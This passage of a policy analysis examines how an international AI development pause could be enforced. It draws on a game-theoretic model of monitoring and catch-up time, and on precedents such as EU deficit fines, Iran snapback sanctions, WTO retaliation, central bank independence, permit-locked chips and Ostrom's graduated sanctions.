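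Monitoring also costs money, and a country will sign only if the pause is still worth more than a race after paying for it. Gan sets the cost to each country at 27 times m. The gain from cooperating is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The minimum m needed to deter cheating reaches this maximum when the window is 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months using unrounded figures. If the window is any shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

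The window shrinks over time because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. A follower that starts cheating later has more computing power and catches up faster, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Average time to a finding that deters | Value of pausing after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
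| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

Monitoring can support the agreement until month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months, but Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years. By month 24, deterring cheating is technically possible, but each country would get only 0.70 after subtracting the burden of deterrence, and would prefer a race worth 1.0.

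Deterrence in this model is weaker than it sounds, because a government that cheats has a 32 percent chance of being detected and so succeeds 68 percent of the time. Even if both countries spent the most they would be willing to pay at the start, the chance of catching a breach in time would be only about 49 percent. That may be enough to deter a government that calculates as the model assumes, but not one that misjudges the odds or values control more than its rival thinks.

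The agreement can hold in this model but isn't guaranteed to, because mutual racing also remains an equilibrium. If each country expects the other to advance, each does better by advancing, with a payoff of 1.0 instead of 0.6, even after both have signed and paid the inspectors.

### What the date depends on

Gan himself chose the national values, the chances of catastrophe in the game and the cost of monitoring, and he says that no evidence guides the national values. The six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's scenario. Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months, that the leader would need 12 months to make its own breach decisive, that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that a country can restart without delay.

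The date is very sensitive to these inputs. If restarting takes two months, the agreement can last only until month 10.9. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, but if it costs twice as much, the agreement can't start. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, so the agreement can't start unless monitoring gets cheaper.

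The result is even more sensitive to how dangerous a race would be. When Gan replaces his chosen risks with the scenario's, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. The threat to restart isn't credible until safety research has reduced that danger, so the agreement holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28 percent chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement barely lasts beyond the first day. I would therefore not treat the 18.9-month figure as a forecast. The finding that growing stocks of chips shorten the response window is much more robust.

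It also bears on how much computing power a treaty should allow. Scher and colleagues' draft lets the Council limit the production of AI chips, partly to stop countries from stockpiling them before leaving. Such a limit would push back Gan's date, while the growth that Plan A favors would bring it forward. Gan also suggests requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research, which would make the pause safer and worth more to both countries and delay the date to month 25.5.

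His model contains no sanctions, but they are easy to add. Suppose sanctions by other countries reduce a cheating country's payoff from 1.0 to 0.5 if inspectors catch it in time. The required chance of detection then falls from 32 to 26 percent, and the shortest workable window falls from 6.89 to 5.4 months. The agreement could last until about month 25 or 26, roughly as long as with matched safety research.

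The sanctions would have a far greater effect if they also hit a country whose breach had succeeded. The required chance of detection would be only 9 percent, and a window of 1.7 months would be enough. This assumes that others could still impose sanctions on a country with a decisive lead in AI, and would want to. A country might have little to fear from sanctions if the others depended on its AI systems.

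### The US–China dialogue in December 2026

The two governments are still far from negotiating such terms. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they set no limits on developing AI. After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In its statement a day later, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported. The next exchange was due by November.

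Neither government is publicly known to have proposed penalties for breaking an AI agreement in these talks, or to have accepted a limit that penalties could enforce. The incident channel could still help with enforcement later. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the first step after a suspected breach is a question that the other government must answer within five days. Officials who already report accidents to each other could ask it through the channel. For this to work, both governments would have to extend the channel to suspected violations and let inspectors check the answers.

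## How can a threatened penalty be made hard to waive?

Punishing a lab cannot undo its breach, and it usually hurts the punisher too. A government that shuts down its best lab loses tax revenue and perhaps military technology, and a cloud company that cuts off a lab loses a customer. The punisher is therefore tempted to forgive the defector or bargain with it, as President Trump did with ZTE. A lab that expects this has little reason to fear the penalty.

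Suppose a penalty would cost a defecting lab 10 and the punisher 4. Both do better by settling. If they share the savings equally, the lab pays the punisher 3, and each is 7 better off than under the penalty. The settlement under an equal split is half the difference between the two costs. If punishing costs the punisher 8, the settlement falls to 1, which is too little to deter a lab that gains 2 by racing. These settlements also assume that the punisher would impose the penalty if talks failed. If the lab knows the punisher wouldn't, it can refuse to pay anything.

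Economists call this problem time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates it with houses on a flood plain. A government may announce that it will not build flood defences there, to discourage people from moving in. But once people live there, it will want to protect them, and because they know this, they build houses there anyway.

A punisher might still act in order to discourage later breaches, but then it shares the benefit with everyone else in the agreement. Suppose making an example of a defector is worth 4 to each of three members, and whoever cuts the defector off loses 6. Together they would gain 12 at a cost of 6, but a member that acts alone loses 2, so each waits for another to do it. They could agree to pay 2 each, but each would then be tempted to hold back its share. (The threat to resume racing avoids this problem when restarting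 benefits the country that does it.)

### How Europe forgave its own members

Members of the euro promised to keep their yearly budget deficits within 3 percent of economic output. Under the Stability and Growth Pact, which the EU adopted mainly at Germany's urging, a country that stayed above the limit would eventually have to pay a deposit that earned no interest. If it did not correct the deficit within two years, the deposit would become a fine. The European Commission, the EU's executive, recommended each step, and the Council, made up of national ministers, had to approve it.

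Germany and France both broke the limit. On 25 November 2003 the Commission asked the ministers to take the last step before sanctions, and they voted it down. Each country could vote on the other's case but not on its own. In the vote on Germany, the other euro members had 60 weighted votes, and 21 were enough to block the step. France and Italy together had 20, so they needed only one more country. Dutzler and Hable (2005), in *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact*, attribute the result to "mutual backing" between the accused and countries that expected to be accused later.

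The ministers then announced that they were putting both procedures on hold and gave the two countries an extra year. The Commission sued. In July 2004 the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled the announcement, partly because the ministers had changed their earlier demands without a proposal from the Commission. But its *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004) accepted that a procedure can stall in practice when the ministers fail to reach a majority, so they could still let a country off by failing to agree. Daniel Gros, who directed a Brussels think tank, told VOA that the Council still "has the last word" on fines.

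In 2011, after a debt crisis, the EU reversed its voting rule for fines, so that a fine of 0.2 percent of a country's output would take effect unless a large majority of ministers rejected it within ten days. The first test came in July 2016, when the ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to cut their deficits. The fines would have been about €2.16 billion for Spain and €359 million for Portugal.

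Neither Spain nor Portugal paid a fine. The Commission had to propose one, but it could recommend cancelling it if the country gave good reasons, and both countries asked for zero. The Council of the European Union rejected many of their arguments. It found in *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2351* (2017) that Spain had suffered no severe downturn in the period and, by one measure, had made no overall fiscal effort when it should have made one worth 3 percent of output. Portugal had argued that a fine would make its deficit harder to correct, but the Council found in *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2350* (2017) that the fine was too small for that. The ministers still cancelled both fines, citing past reforms and new promises. Pierre Moscovici, the commissioner responsible, said a rigid approach would have been "counterproductive and punitive", according to EU Reporter.

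The 2011 reform had moved the power to forgive from the ministers to the Commission. It also meant that ministers who wanted a fine would have needed a large majority to overturn a Commission recommendation of no fine.

The EU did fine Spain €19 million in 2015, because the region of Valencia had misreported its deficit. That fine was much smaller, and a false figure is easier to prove than a lack of effort. Making lab executives certify specific facts has the same advantage.

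### Sanctions that return by default

When Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in 2015, the United Nations arranged to lift its sanctions. Normally, Russia or China could have vetoed any attempt to bring them back. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* therefore reversed the vote:

1. Any one party to the deal could notify the Council of what it considered "significant non-performance".
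2. The Council had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted.
3. If that resolution failed, the old sanctions returned automatically.

Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could bring the sanctions back by vetoing the resolution that kept them lifted, and no other member could veto their return. One determined government was therefore enough to restore the sanctions, even if the others tried to free-ride by leaving enforcement to it.

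France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, only four of the UN Security Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions on Iran lifted, and nine votes were needed (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). A proposal to wait another six months failed by the same vote a week later, and the sanctions returned at the end of 27 September.

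The last stage took only 30 days, but the three governments had waited years to begin it. France's representative said Iran had stopped keeping its commitments in 2019, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The three governments acted seven weeks before their right to restore the sanctions was due to expire, after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

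One reason to hesitate was that the United States had left the deal in 2018, so Iran could say it was not the first to break it. Another was Iran's warning in 2015 that it would stop complying if the sanctions returned. Governments will be reluctant to use a penalty that ends the whole agreement while the accused is still keeping part of it.

Russia and China refused to accept the result. They say the Europeans had no right to trigger the sanctions and that the restrictions expired for good on 18 October 2025. Enforcement still needs their cooperation, because a UN committee oversees the sanctions and a panel of experts is supposed to investigate violations. In April 2026 the two countries opposed an American request to update the sanctions list and rejected the proposed experts, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The National's *Russia and China oppose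 push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reported that the committee still had no chair in September.

On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although 11 members voted for it (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). The British government says the sanctions still bind every state. But the American ambassador has accused Russia of sending Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025, and the United States wants a new monitoring body outside the Council (The National, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026).

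The reversed vote covered the sanctions but not the people who monitor them. An AI treaty that copied it would also have to keep its inspectors in office and funded unless members voted to remove them.

### Trade retaliation and the missing judges

The World Trade Organization (WTO) also reversed its voting rule for penalties. A country that loses a dispute gets a reasonable time to change its policy, normally no more than 15 months. If it misses that deadline, the winner can ask to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. The request succeeds unless every member objects, including the country that made it. Arbitrators can limit the retaliation to the harm the winner is suffering.

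The threat of retaliation can work, though slowly. In March 2002 President George W. Bush put tariffs on imported steel. The WTO's appeal judges ruled against them in November 2003, and the European Union prepared to retaliate against $2.2 billion worth of American goods. Bush lifted the tariffs in December, days before the retaliation was due to start. By then American steelmakers had had more than 20 months of protection, and WTO retaliation does not normally make up for past harm.

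Each member kept an ordinary veto over one step, the appointment of appeal judges. The United States, which thought the judges were exceeding their powers, began blocking all new appointments in 2017. Each appeal needs three judges, but only one remained in December 2019, and none remained a year later.

A country that loses a World Trade Organization case can now appeal to a court that cannot hear it, so the ruling never takes effect. Indonesia did this in December 2022 after losing a case to the European Union over its ban on exporting nickel ore. Some members, including the EU and China, set up a substitute appeal system in 2020, but it binds only those that join. In 2021, the EU also gave itself the power to retaliate when an opponent blocks a case this way.

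### Handing the decision to someone else

Governments can also have the penalty enforced by an agency that does not share their temptation to waive it. Many countries let an independent central bank set interest rates because a government facing an election may want low rates even if they cause inflation later. The economist Kenneth Rogoff argued in 1985 that a government should appoint a central banker who cares more about inflation than the public does but still cares about other goals. An AI enforcement agency might similarly need a head who cares more about enforcing the limits than the member governments do after a breach.

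Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. Independence may not have caused the lower inflation, because countries that dislike inflation may also be more willing to create an independent central bank.

Legal independence is not enough to stop an enforcer from waiving a penalty. EU commissioners may not take instructions from governments, but the Commission still recommended fines of zero for Spain and Portugal. It had a wide mandate and had to work with both countries on many other matters. An agency with a single task and a short list of permitted excuses would have less room to be lenient. The simplest version is an escrow agent holding prepaid bonds, since it only has to follow an arbitrator's ruling.

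A government can also remove the people in charge of enforcing a penalty. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although a 1914 law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct.

British law lets the Treasury overrule the Bank of England on interest rates, but only in extreme economic circumstances. The Treasury has to put the order before Parliament, and the order lapses after 28 days unless both houses approve it. A similar rule would let a government waive a lab's penalty in a real emergency, but ministers would have to defend the decision in public.

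### Chips that need other people's permission

An agency or a council still has to act against a defector, but chips could be built to stop running unless somebody acts to keep them on. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a second processor to each AI chip and sealing both in a tamper-proof enclosure. The second processor can make the chip follow a set of rules, and the power to change those rules could belong to the chip's owner, a group of states or anyone in between.

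The chip might, for example, run only with a permit that expires every 30 days, and several parties would have to sign each renewal. If they suspect a breach, they don't sign. Free-riding then helps enforcement, because a party that does nothing withholds its consent.

The number of signatures required matters a lot. Suppose there are five keyholders who decide independently. Each refuses to sign for a real defector 70 percent of the time and wrongly refuses to sign for an innocent lab 10 percent of the time.

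| Signatures needed | Chance of stopping a defector | Chance of stopping an innocent lab |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 17% | almost 0% |
| 3 of 5 | 84% | 1% |
| 4 of 5 | 97% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 99.8% | 41% |

If all five keyholders have to sign, any one of them can stop a lab that has done nothing wrong, or demand a favour in return for signing. Requiring three or four signatures works much better in this example, but real keyholders would not decide independently. If two of the five were allies of the defector and always signed, a rule requiring two signatures could never stop it.

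The length of the permit determines how quickly the penalty takes effect. If the chips need a new permit every 30 days and the keyholders discover a breach at a random moment, the defector can keep using its chips for another 15 days on average. A one-day permit would stop the defector sooner, but a broken connection could then stop every lab, including those that comply.

The technology is not ready. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart wrote that most of the verification methods they had studied needed years of research. But they thought engineers could design and test one version of these locks in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Two years later, no frontier lab is publicly known to train on chips with such a lock. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* warns that early versions may have weaker security and only simple rules. A lock would have to withstand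 attacks by a government that physically holds the chips and has a strong motive to break it.

Even if the locks on new AI chips worked perfectly, older chips would still lack them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that countries would have to manage their stocks of these older chips.

| Design | What triggers the penalty | Who can stop it | How fast it acts | After a false alarm |
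|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran sanctions | Notice from one party to the deal | The party that gave notice, or the Council if no permanent member vetoes | 30 days | The accuser can withdraw within 30 days; after that, lifting the sanctions takes a new resolution |
| WTO retaliation | A final ruling, then failure to comply | All members together, or a loser that appeals to the empty court | Usually years | Rarely arises, because judges rule first |
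| Independent agency | A breach of its written mandate | A court, or a government that changes the law or removes its leaders | Days to months | The agency or a court reverses the decision |
| Locked chips | Too few signatures on a renewal | Enough keyholders to renew the permit | When the permit expires | The keyholders sign and the chips restart, but the lab has lost the time |

### Automatic penalties or graduated ones?

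A lab can't bargain away a penalty that nobody can waive. But a severe automatic penalty also frightens the people who have to trigger it, and it punishes honest mistakes as harshly as cheating.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that under lasting agreements to share natural resources, a first or minor offence usually brought a small fine, and penalties rose for serious or repeated breaches. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) compared communities that had shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation water, some of them for centuries. In one Japanese village, many households entered the common land before the permitted date because they urgently needed poles for their vegetables. The guards accepted a donation to the village school instead of the usual penalty.

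Ostrom argued that people keep to such rules largely because they believe others do. A small fine shows an offender that someone is watching and reassures everyone else. A very large fine for a lapse in a hard year may turn a usually compliant member against the whole arrangement. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found broad support for her principles, though mostly in small communities with local resources.

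She also describes how the Swiss village of Törbel addressed free-riding. The official who fined people for grazing too many cows kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to enforce the rule. In an AI agreement, the evidence is harder to interpret than a count of cows, so the same payment would encourage false accusations. Splitting forfeited deposits among rivals would have the same effect.

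The greatest difference is how much harm a first offence can do. A farmer who takes water out of turn deprives his neighbours of part of a crop, and they can fine him more heavily if he does it again. A lab that secretly trains a much stronger model may not need to offend again, so an AI agreement can't always start with a warning. Basing the penalty on the size of the breach rather than the number of earlier offences would be safer, since a large overrun would then bring the full penalty at once, while a small one would still bring a small penalty.

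The members could make such a scale automatic too, by writing it down in advance as a schedule that needs no vote. The first step might be a two-week halt to the training run in question, which would begin as soon as an evaluator reported an overrun and end unless the evidence held up. In the earlier example of quarterly checks on three labs, a 5 percent error rate would produce an average of 1.8 false alarms over three years. With two-week halts, the labs would lose less than 1 percent of their combined training time to these mistakes. With automatic six-month halts, they would lose 10 percent, and the evaluators would probably look for reasons not to report their findings.

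The heavier steps need proof, and the members could lose their resolve while it is being gathered. They could keep the halt in place until an arbitrator rules, and end it early only if nearly all of them vote publicly to do so. No lab under investigation should vote on any case, or two defectors could protect each other, as France and Germany did in 2003. While the halt lasts, a guilty lab would gain nothing by dragging out the case, but delay would hurt an innocent one. The arbitrator would therefore need a short deadline, and the agreement would have to specify in advance what happens if the arbitrator misses it.
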